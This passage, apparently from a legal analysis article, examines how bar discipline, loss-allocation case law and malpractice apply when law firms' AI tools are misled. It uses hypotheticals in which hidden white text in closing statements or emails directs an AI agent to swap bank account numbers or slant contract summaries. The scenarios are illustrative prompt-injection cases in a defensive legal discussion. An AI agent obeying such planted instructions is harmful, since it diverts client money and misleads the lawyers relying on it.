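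| The accountant's closing statement shows the right account number, but hidden text tells AI tools to use another. The agent sends the wire by itself | The hacked network | Probably, if the agent could pay any account without approval |
| The same hidden text changes the number, but the agent only prepares the wire. A partner approves it without a callback | The spoofed email | Yes |

A firm can't repair its AI vendor's servers, and the Bar's list of precautions mostly covers the firm's own passwords, software and staff. But the firm chose to let the vendor hold credentials that could empty the account. Reasonable care must therefore include choosing the vendor carefully and, more importantly, considering whether the tool needs the power to move money. If the tool only needed to read balances, the firm will struggle to explain why the tool could also make transfers.

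The analogy gets weaker if the thief works for the vendor. The protection in North Carolina's opinion covers theft by someone "not employed or supervised by the lawyer". The firm doesn't employ a vendor's engineer, but the duty to supervise under Rule 5.3 extends to outside nonlawyers. A bar would probably not treat the engineer like the firm's own bookkeeper, but the opinion's wording permits the argument that it should.

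A case in which a hidden instruction makes a firm's AI agent pay a thief only partly resembles the forged cheques and the spoofed email. The firm's lawyer would compare it to the forged cheques because no person at the firm saw anything wrong. However, the cheque forger needed nothing from the lawyer, while this thief needed the firm to have given an agent the power to pay. Disciplinary counsel would compare it to the spoofed email because the firm followed a stranger's payment instruction without a callback, though the lawyer in that case had read the instruction and no one at this firm had.

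The hacked network is a better match. An outsider gained control of the firm's system, so the firm's responsibility depends on how it set that system up. It could have limited the agent to accounts that a lawyer had already confirmed by telephone, or required a person to approve each wire. Both controls cost little compared with a $2 million payment. A firm that had neither would probably have to replace the money, and the lack of a visible warning would be a weak defense.

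A firm has a good claim to North Carolina's protection if it used a confirmed list and lost the money because an undisclosed flaw let the agent bypass the list.

When a partner approves the payment without calling to confirm the account number, the spoofed-email case governs. A call catches a false number whether it came from an email, a forged letter or software. The partner can't defend skipping the call by saying the AI tool read the statement, because the Bar would have required the same call if a paralegal had read it.

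The partner does have one reasonable point, because an AI tool may hide warning signs from the lawyer. In the North Carolina case, the message itself announced a change from a mailed cheque to a wire. An AI tool may simply display a payee and an account number, with no sign that they differ from those in the statement. A policy of calling back whenever instructions change works only if somebody notices the change, and the lawyer is now relying on the tool to read the instructions. Similarly, if an intake agent had handled Robin's correspondence and reported only "new client, debt collected, payment requested", Robin would not have seen any of the red flags in it.

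This should seldom excuse the firm, because it decided to stop reading the originals. The problem is also easy to avoid. Chandler, in *Safeguarding client funds in the age of wire fraud*, recommends confirming every wire instruction by voice, not only changed ones. She describes a divorce lawyer who received false instructions from a familiar address. The hacker was already inside the email account, so the address had no odd letter to notice, and only a call would have exposed the fraud.

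A callback also depends on the phone number being genuine. If the agent can edit the firm's contact records, a planted note could make it replace the seller's phone number with the thief's a week before it replaces the account number. The partner would then reach the thief despite following Bolac's advice exactly. Firms should keep the numbers they use for callbacks where the agent can't change them.

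### Is hidden text a "new twist"?

North Carolina's regulators have left lawyers some room to excuse falling for unfamiliar frauds. An article from the State Bar's journal, reprinted in the Wake Bar Flyer (2022), concludes that "absent a new twist" on the scheme, lawyers can no longer fairly claim that wire fraud duped them. A lawyer whose AI tool followed instructions hidden in white text would argue that this was a new twist.

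The lawyer in the email case could have spotted the wrong letter in the address, but even a careful reader can't see white type on a white page. Copying a closing statement into a plain text editor would reveal the hidden text in seconds, but a busy firm would struggle to do this for every attachment it receives. A lawyer should therefore not face discipline merely for missing hidden text.

As in email fraud, the attack leaves money about to go to an account that nobody has confirmed, and lawyers have known the remedy for a decade. When a payment is diverted, manipulation of the AI tool should therefore be a defence only if the thief also got round a proper callback or an equivalent control.

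Disciplinary counsel might also argue that the firm saw a red flag months before the attack, when it read the vendor's warnings about planted instructions and switched the agent on anyway. This argument is persuasive when the vendor's warning pointed to a particular control, such as approval before payment, and the firm left that control off. A general warning shouldn't be enough on its own, because vendors warn about this attack in general terms, and every firm that uses their tools would then be at fault whenever an attack succeeded.

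The payment cases are less helpful when the tool slants a summary. The buyer's lawyer who missed the liability cap had no changed account number to notice and could not have settled the matter with a telephone call. Comparing the two drafts is the closest equivalent to a callback, because it takes little effort and doesn't rely on the tool that the attacker may have misdirected. But no bar has spent ten years telling lawyers to compare drafts in case a hidden note has corrupted their summary. It would therefore be premature for a panel to apply the cheque opinion's "unexcused" language to this lawyer, although it could still find that failing to read the contract was incompetent on ordinary grounds.

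### How much does the lawyer's state of mind matter?

The deceived lawyer's usual defence is an honest mistake. It seldom defeats the charge, but it has a large effect on the sanction.

Rule 1.15 does not require intent, as the Alaska Bar Association points out. It quotes the *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary by legal scholars, which says that a few offences, such as failing to keep proper books, are violations "no matter what the lawyer's state of mind". If a state treats the record-keeping duty as absolute, a lawyer whose AI bookkeeping tool corrupts the trust account ledger could therefore be in breach even if the lawyer was not careless.

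A lawyer isn't necessarily responsible for a theft from the account. When a stranger steals the money, North Carolina considers whether the lawyer took reasonable care, and Alaska requires only reasonable precautions. North Carolina's opinions are stricter when a lawyer pays out against a deposit before the bank has finally credited it. The lawyer must then make up any resulting loss, even though the Bar sometimes permits early payment. A firm therefore shouldn't let an AI agent treat an "available" balance as cleared money.

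Negligence is enough to support a charge of incompetence in most states, and a charge of failing to take reasonable precautions under Rules 1.6(c), 5.1 and 5.3. Charges of deceit or knowingly misleading a court require a guilty state of mind, so they rarely apply to a lawyer fooled by an outsider unless the lawyer later lies about it.

Once the authority has found a violation, the ABA sanctions standards direct it to consider the duty, the lawyer's mental state, the actual or potential injury, and any aggravating or mitigating factors. For client property, they generally recommend:

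| The lawyer's conduct | Usual sanction | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly converts client property, with actual or potential injury | Disbarment | A partner sees that the agent has sent client money to the firm's own account, and spends it |
| Knows or should know of improper dealing with it, with actual or potential injury | Suspension | A partner keeps using an agent after it has twice paid the wrong client's money |
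| Is negligent, with actual or potential injury | Reprimand | A partner approves the $2 million wire without a callback |
| Is negligent, with little or no actual or potential injury | Admonition | The agent sends a $40 refund to the wrong person |

The North Dakota Court System publishes the same four standards as its own.

The words "should know" in the suspension standard arguably cover a lawyer who negligently overlooks a risk, so a panel could put the failure to call back in either of the two middle rows. North Carolina's results suggest that a single mistake belongs in the lower one, and that suspension is for a lawyer who had specific reason to know that something was wrong.

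The standard for suspending a lawyer over client money covers one who "should know" the money is being mishandled, but the standard for confidences requires the lawyer to reveal them "knowingly". If a managing partner ignores a log full of warnings about an agent, and the agent then misdirects both money and emails, the partner could face suspension over the money but only a reprimand over the emails. That difference is hard to justify when the misdirected emails harm the client more.

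Recovering the money may not reduce the sanction as much as a lawyer hopes. Potential injury includes foreseeable harm that probably would have happened without an intervening event, such as a bank's recall of the wire. The ABA Journal's *Weekly Briefs* reports that North Carolina reprimanded three lawyers after they or their staff wired money to thieves without verifying the instructions. One had to replace more than $573,000 and another more than $124,000. The third recovered the money but was still reprimanded.

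### Does one lapse usually lead to discipline?

For a diverted payment in North Carolina, it now usually does. The State Bar's 2021 notice of heavier discipline, which Reeves, in *NC State Bar Warns of Heightened Discipline for Wire Fraud*, reprints in full, says that the Bar had opened 55 files on lawyers who failed to take adequate precautions. It lists 20 outcomes from July 2019 onwards:

- eleven admonitions;
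- two reprimands;
- one referral to the Disciplinary Hearing Commission, which tries serious cases;
- six dismissals with a letter of warning or caution.

Thirteen of the 20 therefore ended in discipline, or 65 percent, not counting the referral. That rate doesn't apply to every lawyer who skips a callback, because most skipped callbacks do no harm and nobody reports them. The figures also leave out lawyers who lost money despite proper precautions, and they don't show how many of the 13 had made earlier mistakes. But they make it hard to argue that a regulator will overlook a careless payment because it happened only once.

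The sanctions were fairly light. The ABA's standards would suggest a reprimand for most negligent losses of client money, but admonitions outnumbered reprimands by more than five to one. North Carolina's labels may not match the ABA's exactly. Chandler dates the three wire cases to 2023, and by then the Bar was issuing reprimands.

An isolated error in a summary is less likely to lead to discipline. The ABA's standards recommend only an admonition when a lawyer negligently misjudges their own competence in an isolated instance and causes little or no actual or potential injury. A first complaint about a tool that slanted a minor lease summary might well end in a warning letter. The buyer's missing liability cap is more serious because of the potential loss and because the lawyer advised on the contract without reading it.

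Regulators also see a skewed sample. A lawyer who skips 200 callbacks but is never targeted by a thief has behaved worse than one who skips a single callback and loses $573,000, but only the second comes to the Bar's attention. A panel judging an AI incident should keep in mind that it, too, is seeing a case that went wrong. It will know exactly where the attacker hid the instruction and which setting would have stopped it, and both will look more obvious than they did to the lawyer.

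### How warnings raise the standard

North Carolina changed its treatment of wire fraud in stages:

| Date | What the State Bar did |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Sent lawyers its first alert about false wire instructions |
| October 2015 | Adopted the opinion requiring a lawyer who skipped a callback to replace the money |
| May 2017 | Warned that lawyers were still falling for the scam |
| July 2019 | Imposed its first permanent discipline for it |
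| January 2021 | Adopted the opinion on warning clients |
| Autumn 2021 | Gave notice of "more serious professional discipline" |

The North Carolina State Bar's alert (2017) put the losses to clients and firms in the millions of dollars. At that time, a careless lawyer had to replace the money but could still expect the grievance to be dismissed. Discipline came almost four years after the duty to repay. The Bar said it made the change because, after nearly three years of educating lawyers, it concluded that they should be fully aware of the danger.

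Like North Carolina, California has issued warnings. The State Bar of California's *Fraud Alert* describes unauthorised changes to wire instructions as a growing threat and says that trust account scams have been around for over a decade. A lawyer can't safely rely on silence from the local bar when insurers, police and other states have all published the same advice.

Letting warnings raise the standard in this way is defensible, even though a sole practitioner may never have read the alerts and the conduct that led to a warning letter in 2017 was no more careful than the conduct that led to an admonition in 2019. The rules are based on what a reasonable lawyer would do, which depends on what a reasonable lawyer could know. The gradual approach also gave lawyers notice before they lost their clean records. North Carolina's reasoning is weaker in assuming that publishing a warning is the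 same as teaching lawyers what to do. The Bar's advice worked as a standard because it included a simple instruction to stop, call and verify.

Lawyers have no equally simple instruction for planted text. The first prominent warning to them was Judge Spader's decision in August 2026. In North Carolina, the first discipline over email fraud came four years and three months after the bar's first alert. At that pace, the first sanctions over planted text would come in late 2030. They may well come sooner, because regulators have already dealt with email fraud and bars now tell lawyers to study the risks of an AI agent before using it.

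There's no reason to give lawyers a new grace period for payment fraud because an AI tool was involved. A lawyer who approves an unconfirmed wire in December 2026 has had more than eleven years of warnings about unconfirmed wires, regardless of where the account number came from. The lawyer with the slanted summary has had only a few months of warnings about that risk.

A firm's own experience can shorten the period further. If a firm catches a planted note in March, leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, and loses a client's money to a similar note in June, it can't claim that the profession had not yet learned of the risk. The March incident would also support the argument that the partners knew or should have known how the agent might handle the client's money, which could raise the sanction from a reprimand to a suspension.

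## Who bears the loss when a payment is diverted?

People and businesses reported losing $3.05 billion to email payment fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only investment fraud cost more. Complaints about email payment fraud rose about 16 percent from 2024, to 24,768, and losses rose 10 percent. The average loss was about $123,000, compared with about $21,000 across all complaints to the centre. These totals leave out victims who never complained, and they don't show how many victims were law firms or their clients.

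Banks can sometimes stop a diverted payment. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze $1.16 billion from 3,900 thefts of various kinds, and succeeded with 58 percent of it. In one case, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 on the instructions of someone impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers could not get the receiving bank to help, but the FBI reached the bank while the whole sum was still in the account.

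If nobody stops a diverted payment, the payer and the payee usually disagree about which of them must bear the loss, since the payer has already sent the money and the payee has received nothing. Ethics opinions on payment fraud don't settle this dispute, because they address a lawyer's duties to clients and the bar, not the duties the parties to a deal owe each other.

### A rule borrowed from cheques

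Most American courts that have faced the question put the loss on the party best placed to prevent the fraud by taking reasonable care, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Business Email Compromise Fraud*. Courts derive this best-position rule, which they often call the impostor rule, from section 3-404 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model business statutes that the states adopt.

Section 3-404 deals with cheques and similar documents. Suppose a thief poses as a supplier and persuades a company to write the supplier a cheque. The thief signs the supplier's name on the back, and a bank pays out. Under paragraph (a), the signature counts as valid in favour of a bank that acted in good faith, so the loss falls first on the company. Under paragraph (d), the company can recover from the bank if the bank's lack of ordinary care substantially contributed to the loss, but only "to the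 extent" that it did (quoted in full in Wernick, 2025, *Risk Allocation in Fraudulent Funds Transfers to Cybercriminals*).

Courts have applied this provision well beyond its original purpose, which was to divide a loss between a deceived customer and someone who paid or accepted a cheque. A payee waiting for a wire transfer has done neither. Paragraph (d) also calls for the loss to be shared, but most courts put all of it on one party.

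Texas courts reach a similar result without relying on Article 3, the part of the Code that contains section 3-404. Andrews Myers explains that the court in *Prosper Florida* relied on Texas common law and placed the loss on whichever party the factfinder considers "most at fault".

The law is still new. California's first published appellate decision on a diverted settlement came in May 2025. Reminger describes *Yangtze*, an April 2026 ruling, as apparently the first on the question from an Ohio appeals court.

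### The restaurant that had to pay again

The California case is *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Development Corp.* Brian Thomas sued the company over an altercation with staff at one of its bars, and in the summer of 2023 it agreed to pay him $475,000. Proskauer explains that the written settlement called for payment by cheque to the trust account of Thomas's lawyers. A week later, someone posing as those lawyers emailed the company's lawyers and asked for a wire transfer instead.

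The defence lawyers spoke to someone by telephone before sending the money, but according to Williams Mullen, that person was the "Head of Finance" named in one of the impostor's emails. The two sides discovered the theft on 10 October, about a month after the first false email.

Accounts of the decision by Legal Newsline and by Axelrad (2025), in *When settlement funds are wired to an imposter*, describe several warning signs that the defence lawyers missed:

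- The new instructions replaced the agreed cheque with a wire.
- They left out Thomas's name and any reference to a client trust account.
- The sender's address differed slightly from the real one.
- A telephone number in the email did not work.
- A second false email arrived within minutes of the first.

The dead telephone number should have made the lawyers more careful about whom they called. The Court of Appeal suggested they could have compared the emails with earlier genuine ones or looked up the other firm on the state bar's website.

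The trial judge had found neither side negligent, but the Court of Appeal held that he could still decide which was better placed to prevent the fraud. The best-position rule can therefore put a loss on a party who would not be liable in negligence.

The company argued that Thomas should bear at least part of the loss. It reasoned that someone must have broken into his lawyers' computers, because the impostor knew about the settlement. The court found that the evidence didn't support this. The impostor had contacted Thomas's lawyers only after the money had been wired, and nothing showed that their conduct had helped the fraud succeed. The company also complained that it was now paying $950,000 for a $475,000 case. The court disagreed, since the settlement was still $475,000 and the rest had been stolen. Thomas did not get interest for the period before judgment.

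The court entered judgment against the company, even though its lawyers had missed the signs. Malpractice law determines whether a client in that position can recover from its own lawyer.

### Should a payer call when nothing looks wrong?

A payer whose AI tool followed instructions in hidden text would point out that *Thomas* involved several visible warnings, while nobody at the payer's firm saw anything odd. The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals' decision in *Mile High, LLC v. Flying M Aviation, Inc.* (2024) seriously weakens that argument.

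The payer in that case had agreed to settle for $50,000. At 12:59 p.m. on 12 July 2022, the payee's lawyer emailed wiring instructions, which never arrived. Five hours later, the payer's lawyer received an email that looked identical to the payee's lawyer's earlier messages but named a different bank. The payer wired the money two days later. Meanwhile, the impostor posed as the payer's lawyer and wrote to the payee's lawyer, blaming the delay on internal approvals. Nobody discovered the theft until 26 July.

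The court accepted that the payer's lawyer "had no reason to believe" the instructions were false. The payer still had to pay again, because it was sending a large sum and could easily have checked. The payee's side didn't know about the false instructions, so it had no chance to stop the wire.

In the court's view, the payer reasonably relied on the email but should still have checked it, because believing the email wasn't enough to justify wiring $50,000. The payer's only real chance to prevent the loss was just before it sent the money, when a call would have taken almost no effort.

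The decision has limits as a precedent. The payer disputed only how the trial court had applied the best-position rule, not whether the rule applied, and two of the five judges agreed with the result but not expressly with the reasoning. Strictly, the court decided which party to a settlement had to bear a loss, although Barron & Newburger's *Lawyers’ Fraud Avoidance Duties Clarified* (2024), a note circulated by a Los Angeles County Bar Association insurance broker, presents the ruling as clarifying lawyers' duties.

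The payer also bore the loss in *Erie v. WAWGD*, a dispute over a $240,000 settlement. It still owed the money because, according to Greenberg Traurig, it could have called the payee's lawyer to confirm a change from the signed agreement. Vinson & Elkins (2024) reports that in *Benchellal v. Okonite*, a federal court in Houston rejected a claim to recover stolen money from the other side.

### When the payee's lawyer already knew

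The payee can also bear the loss. In *Bile v. RREMC, LLC*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia decided in August 2016, Amangoua Bile had settled an employment claim for $65,000, including $63,000 in damages. Six days after the signing, his lawyer, Uduak Ubom, received an email that seemed to come from Bile and asked for the money to go to a Barclays account in London. The sender's address ended in "aoi.com" instead of "aol.com". Ubom telephoned Bile, who said he hadn't sent it. Ubom then deleted the email and did not tell the other side about it.

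Two days later the thief used Ubom's real email account to send the same London bank details to the defence lawyer, whose firm wired the $63,000. Bile's lawyer asked about the money two days after that, but it was already gone.

The judge found no applicable precedent and stated a new rule. A lawyer with actual knowledge that an outsider is targeting a case for fraud "must either alert opposing counsel or must bear the losses" to which the lawyer's silence substantially contributed. The court treated the lawyer as the client's agent, so the loss fell on the client, Bile, who had to drop his lawsuit without receiving the $63,000.

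In *Bile*, the judge faulted the lawyer, Ubom, for failing to pass on what he knew, but made no finding that poor security had let the hacker in. Arnall Golden Gregory describes the case more broadly, as one in which a lawyer was careless because a hacker got into his email.

The judge also held that the defence lawyer had taken ordinary care, which is the weaker part of the decision. The false email came from the right account, addressed the lawyer by the usual nickname and contained Ubom's usual typing errors. But two hours earlier, Ubom had emailed the defence Bile's home address in Virginia so that it could send a cheque there. The later courts would probably treat a sudden switch to a London bank as a red flag. Bile argued that banks, the FBI and the bar recommended calling to confirm, but he put none of their advice in evidence. A payee making that argument now could give the court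 plenty of published advice to that effect.

The duty to warn still holds despite this criticism, and it fits planted instructions well. If the payee's law firm finds hidden text telling its AI tool to change the bank details for a live settlement, the firm knows that somebody is trying to take the money. It should get its client's consent and warn the payer's lawyer the same day. A client waiting to be paid has every reason to consent.

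"Actual knowledge" is a demanding test, and a warning in a log that nobody reads probably doesn't meet it. But a firm that escapes the specific rule in *Bile* by not looking can still lose under the general one, because the factors Proskauer lists include how well each side secured its computer system and whether anyone had broken into it before.

### Is it simply an unpaid debt?

In *Peeples v. Carolina Container* (2021), a federal court in Georgia held a company liable for a payment it had mistakenly sent to a hacker, without considering who was best placed to prevent the loss. The company owed Peeples the money under an agreement to buy assets. Arnall Golden Gregory reports that the court found the answer "relatively straightforward". The agreement required the company to compensate Peeples for losses from any failure to perform, and "[c]ontract liability is strict liability". Because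 Peeples hadn't received the money, the company still owed it, however careful it had been.

The court also criticised the best-position rule, although neither party had asked it to apply the rule and its remarks are arguably not binding. It reasoned that a hacked email is not a cheque, and that extending Article 3 to hacked emails comes close to making law from the bench.

That is a good objection. The Code's treatment of stolen cheques also supports *Peeples*. Under the official comment to section 3-420, which the judge in *Bile* quoted, a payee who never receives a cheque keeps the right to the debt it was meant to pay. The *Peeples* approach is also cheaper to apply, because nobody needs to hire experts to examine two email systems.

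Its weakness is that it ignores the payee's silence as well as the payer's care, so in a case like *Bile* the payer would have to pay twice even though the payee's lawyer knew about the thief. Contract law can avoid this without borrowing from Article 3, since a party generally can't rely on a failure it caused. The better rule is that the payer still owes the debt and must pay again unless the payee's side knew of the fraud and kept quiet, or otherwise materially helped it succeed. This rule doesn't treat an email as a cheque, and it produces the same winner as the courts did in *Thomas*, *Mile High*, *Bile* and *Peeples*.

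The parties can also allocate the loss by contract. Chandler suggests using engagement letters to put the risk of unverified instructions on whoever skipped the agreed check. But an engagement letter binds only the lawyer and the client, so the settlement or purchase agreement needs the same term. If either side uses AI agents, the term should require a call between two named people.

### Can a court divide the loss?

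Although section 3-404(d) calls for dividing the loss, courts seldom do so. The strongest support for division comes from *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), in which a hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent false wire instructions to the buyer of a fleet of vehicles. Each side had evidence that the other was at fault, so the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals sent the case back. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, the factfinder would have had to "apportion the loss according to their comparative fault". The parties settled before anyone decided the shares.

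A federal judge in California divided a loss in November 2025. *Title Co., Investor Must Split Blame In $13M Escrow Fraud Suit* (Mandato, 2025) reports that an investor had wired $13 million into escrow for a half share in a 17-hotel deal, and that the judge found the title company partly liable for mishandling the money. In what appears to be the same ruling, described by Orrick (2025), the escrow company had uncritically followed instructions from suspect people, and the investor's principals had been careless with their own money. The judge held the two sides equally responsible and halved the damages.

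The investor sued for negligence, and negligence law in most states reduces damages when the claimant was partly at fault. A payee who sues to enforce a settlement, however, is claiming a debt, and courts usually enforce a debt in full or not at all. This may explain why judges in settlement cases tend to put the whole loss on one party.

### England's stricter rule for solicitors

In England, a payer who sends money to an impostor generally still owes the payee. English law differs more sharply from the American cases in how it treats the payer's own solicitor, who holds client money on trust and may pay it out only as the client has authorised. If the client authorised payment to the real seller and the solicitor paid an impostor instead, the solicitor has committed a breach of trust, even without being negligent.

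The leading case is *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya*, which the Court of Appeal decided in May 2018. Dreamvar, a small property company, agreed to buy a London property for £1.1 million from a man impersonating the owner. Its solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, released the purchase money to the impostor's solicitors, who passed it on. The trial judge found that Mishcon had not been negligent. But Dreamvar had authorised the firm to release the money only for a genuine sale, and there had been none, so Mishcon was liable for the loss.

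Section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925 lets a court relieve a trustee of all or part of their liability if they acted honestly and reasonably and "ought fairly to be excused". Mishcon had acted honestly and reasonably, but the trial judge refused relief because the loss would have been disastrous for Dreamvar, while Mishcon was insured and far better able to bear it. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision by two to one, with Lady Justice Gloster dissenting. It also held the impostor's solicitors liable to Dreamvar, so Mishcon could seek a contribution from them.

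Rule 6.1 of the Solicitors Regulation Authority's Accounts Rules requires a firm to immediately replace money that someone has improperly withdrawn from a client account. The rule has no exception for a firm that took reasonable care. The firm may later recover the money from somebody else, but its clients shouldn't have to wait while it tries. By contrast, North Carolina's bar would excuse a careful firm from replacing the money after a hacker emptied its trust account.

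The English approach makes solicitors almost guarantors against frauds that they could not reasonably have detected. One argument for this is that a firm handles many such payments and can spread the cost of a rare loss, whereas a client may make only one large payment in a lifetime. The Alaska Bar Association takes the opposite view, that lawyers are not guarantors.

### A poisoned email and $475,000

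Suppose the buyer and seller in the contract example later dispute the price adjustment, and the buyer agrees to pay the seller $475,000. The settlement agreement names the seller's bank account. The buyer's law firm holds the money and uses an AI agent to keep its payment records.

An outsider who has learned of the settlement sends the firm what looks like a routine delivery notice. It contains hidden instructions for AI tools to replace the seller's account number with another, and the agent follows them. Three days later, a bookkeeper uses the firm's records to prepare the wire, and a partner approves it without calling anyone. The money is lost, although nothing has gone wrong on the seller's side.

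Under the best-position rule, the buyer must pay the seller another $475,000. The buyer's lawyer would argue that no person saw a false instruction, so there were no red flags to miss. But *Mile High* required a check even though the false instructions looked genuine, and the buyer's firm had a better opportunity to check than the payer in that case. The partner could have compared the wire with the account number in the signed agreement. The firm had also chosen to let an agent change bank details even though it reads email from strangers, while the seller couldn't have prevented any of this.

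In *Bile*, the judge attributed each lawyer's conduct to the client. A firm's decisions about its software are part of its conduct, so the court doesn't need to decide whether an AI agent can be careless. The buyer's side can't move the loss to the seller by showing that its tool caused the mistake.

A court following *Peeples* would reach the same result faster. The buyer promised to pay the seller, and the seller has received nothing.

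Dividing the loss makes no difference here either. The seller did nothing careless, so its share is zero, as Thomas's was.

In England the buyer would also still owe the seller, but the buyer's solicitors would have to replace the $475,000 paid out of their client account. They would be very unlikely to get relief under section 61, because a court would probably consider it unreasonable to wire that much without checking the account number. If the buyer had paid from its own bank account, using details from the firm's records, the firm would never have held the money on trust, and the buyer would have to prove negligence.

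### The same theft through the payee's tool

In a variation, the outsider sends the email with the hidden instruction to the seller's law firm instead, and the AI agent there follows the instruction. It replies in the existing email thread from the seller's lawyer's real account and gives the buyer's firm the thief's bank details as the seller's updated ones. The seller's lawyer doesn't notice. The partner at the buyer's firm believes the message and wires the money without calling to confirm.

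| Approach | What the buyer still owes if its own agent was misled | What the buyer still owes if the seller's tool was misled |
|---|---|---|
| Best position | $475,000 | Probably $475,000, but the seller has a real case to answer |
| Contract | $475,000 | $475,000 or nothing, depending on whether the email binds the seller |
| Split | $475,000 | Part of it, such as $285,000 |
| England | $475,000, which its solicitors must fund | $475,000 or nothing, with a better case for relieving its solicitors |

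Both sides can now argue from the best-position rule. The buyer can say that the message came from the correct address, in the correct thread, and that only the seller's firm could have stopped its own agent from sending bank details. The seller can reply that a call to its lawyer would still have exposed the fraud. *Mile High* favours the seller, though the court stressed that nobody had hacked the account of the payee's lawyer to send the false email. In *Beau Townsend*, where the hacker did get into the payee's email, the appeals court thought the question needed a trial.

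Most courts would probably still make the buyer bear the loss, because it skipped such an easy check. Under *Bile*, the seller would bear the loss instead if someone at its firm had found the planted text before the wire went out and said nothing. The outcome would also change if the buyer's partner had called the number on file and the seller's AI receptionist had confirmed the false details. The buyer would then have done what the courts ask of a payer, and the seller's own system would have made the check fail.

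In *Bile*, an intruder wrote the false email. The contract approach becomes less predictable when the seller's own software writes it, because the buyer can argue that it followed the seller's payment instructions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment this includes the acts of the person's software. If the message binds the seller, the buyer has paid and owes nothing more.

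The seller's best answer is the settlement agreement. The one in *Bile* allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, and many agreements contain a similar clause. If the seller's agreement has such a clause and names the bank account, the agent's email probably didn't change where the buyer had to pay, so the buyer would still owe the full $475,000. If the agreement left the account details to follow by email, the buyer's argument is much stronger.

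The case for dividing the loss is strongest in this version, because the seller's firm let an AI agent send payment details unsupervised and the buyer's firm wired $475,000 without calling to confirm them. If a factfinder put 60 percent of the fault on the buyer and 40 percent on the seller, the buyer would pay the seller a further $285,000 and the seller would lose the remaining $190,000. These percentages are only an illustration, and no court has yet set them for a subverted tool. Dividing the loss would give both firms a reason to be careful, but it would also mean a long argument over two sets of logs and permissions.

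An English court would first have to decide whether the message binds the seller. If it does, the buyer's debt is gone, and its solicitors have no loss to make good. If it doesn't, the buyer's solicitors are again liable for paying the wrong person. They would have a more plausible argument for relief than before, since the instructions came from the other firm's genuine account. But they would have to explain why they didn't call, and *Dreamvar* shows that even a reasonable solicitor may have to pay. The buyer's solicitors might then claim a contribution from the seller's solicitors, whose agent sent the false details.

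## Would a malpractice claim succeed?

A client who bears the loss from a diverted payment or a bad contract may sue its lawyer for malpractice. *Georgia Legal Malpractice Law 2026* (2026) takes the elements of the claim from the Georgia Supreme Court's decision in *Tante v. Herring*. The client must have employed the lawyer, the lawyer must have failed to use ordinary care, skill and diligence, and that failure must have proximately caused damage. Other states word the elements differently, but the client generally has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

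The buyer whose lawyer missed the liability cap can prove duty easily and breach fairly easily. The claim is most likely to fail on causation, because the buyer has to show that it would have been better off if the lawyer had mentioned the cap.

### Who can sue

The buyer hired the lawyer, so nobody will dispute that the lawyer owed the buyer a duty of care. It is less clear whether other people who relied on the tool's output can sue. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Ethics Committee* (2001) explains that under section 51 of the Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers, a lawyer owes a duty of care to a nonclient whom the lawyer invites to rely on the lawyer's opinion, if the nonclient does rely on it and is not too remote. The bank lending the purchase money could probably sue on that basis if the lawyer had also sent it the summary. Its case would be weaker if the buyer had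 passed on the summary without the lawyer's knowledge.

Breaking a conduct rule doesn't create a duty of care. Melcher Law describes a case in which a man argued that lawyers owed him such a duty under Rule 1.15, which covers safekeeping property. The D.C. Court of Appeals held that the conduct rules may help to establish the standard of care but are "not the source" of the duty.

### How a court decides what a careful lawyer does

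The treatise chapter *Legal Malpractice* quotes the Restatement's standard of competence and diligence "normally exercised by lawyers" in similar circumstances. It also reports that South Carolina applies one standard across the state. *Attorney Malpractice* instead compares the lawyer with others in "the same or similar locality". A small-town lawyer could use the local standard to argue that nobody nearby knew about planted instructions, but that argument is weak if the lawyer bought the same software as firms in the capital.

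The client usually needs an expert witness, normally another lawyer, to explain what the standard required and how the defendant fell short, unless the carelessness is obvious to a layperson. The buyer might call both a deal lawyer and a security specialist. The specialist can explain how white text reaches the model but not how deal lawyers review an opponent's draft. If the deal lawyer testifies only that "I would never trust an AI summary," the testimony doesn't establish the profession's standard because it describes a personal habit.

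Breaking a conduct rule may also be evidence of carelessness. Under section 52 of the Restatement, the jury may consider the rule when applying the standard of care, if the rule exists to protect people in the client's position and is relevant to the claim. The judge may also explain the rule to the jury. The Energy Bar Association committee thought that this arguably went against the spirit of the Model Rules, which don't seem intended to play such a large role in malpractice trials. The buyer can readily use Rules 1.1 and 1.6, which protect clients. Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, would fit poorly because it mainly protects the court.

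Ethics opinions on AI are less directly relevant, because section 52 refers to rules and statutes, and most opinions are only advisory. An expert can still cite them to show what bars were telling lawyers at the time. They support the claim that the buyer's lawyer should have checked whether the summary was complete, but give much less support to a claim that the lawyer should have looked for hidden text, which hardly any of them mention.

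ACEDS describes the standard of care as "technology-neutral", which is right for reading contracts. A lawyer who would have had to read the seller's draft before AI tools existed still has to read it. But ACEDS goes too far in holding law firms "fully responsible for the outcomes" of their AI systems, because a bad outcome isn't malpractice unless someone was careless.

### What if hardly any lawyers screen documents?

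The buyer's lawyer may argue that failing to inspect incoming documents for hidden text can't be negligent because few firms do it. Law firms have started recommending such checks since the Elliott decision. In August 2026, for example, Lee and Wood advised firms to check documents as they enter the system rather than check the answers that come out. But this recommendation doesn't show that most lawyers follow it.

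The classic answer to this defence comes from the American judge Learned Hand in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges passed a safe harbour in fair weather and then met a gale, and two barges sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but the tugs missed it because the masters' personal radios didn't work. The tugs' owner argued that the industry had not generally adopted radios. Hand replied that an entire industry could have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and held the tugs liable.

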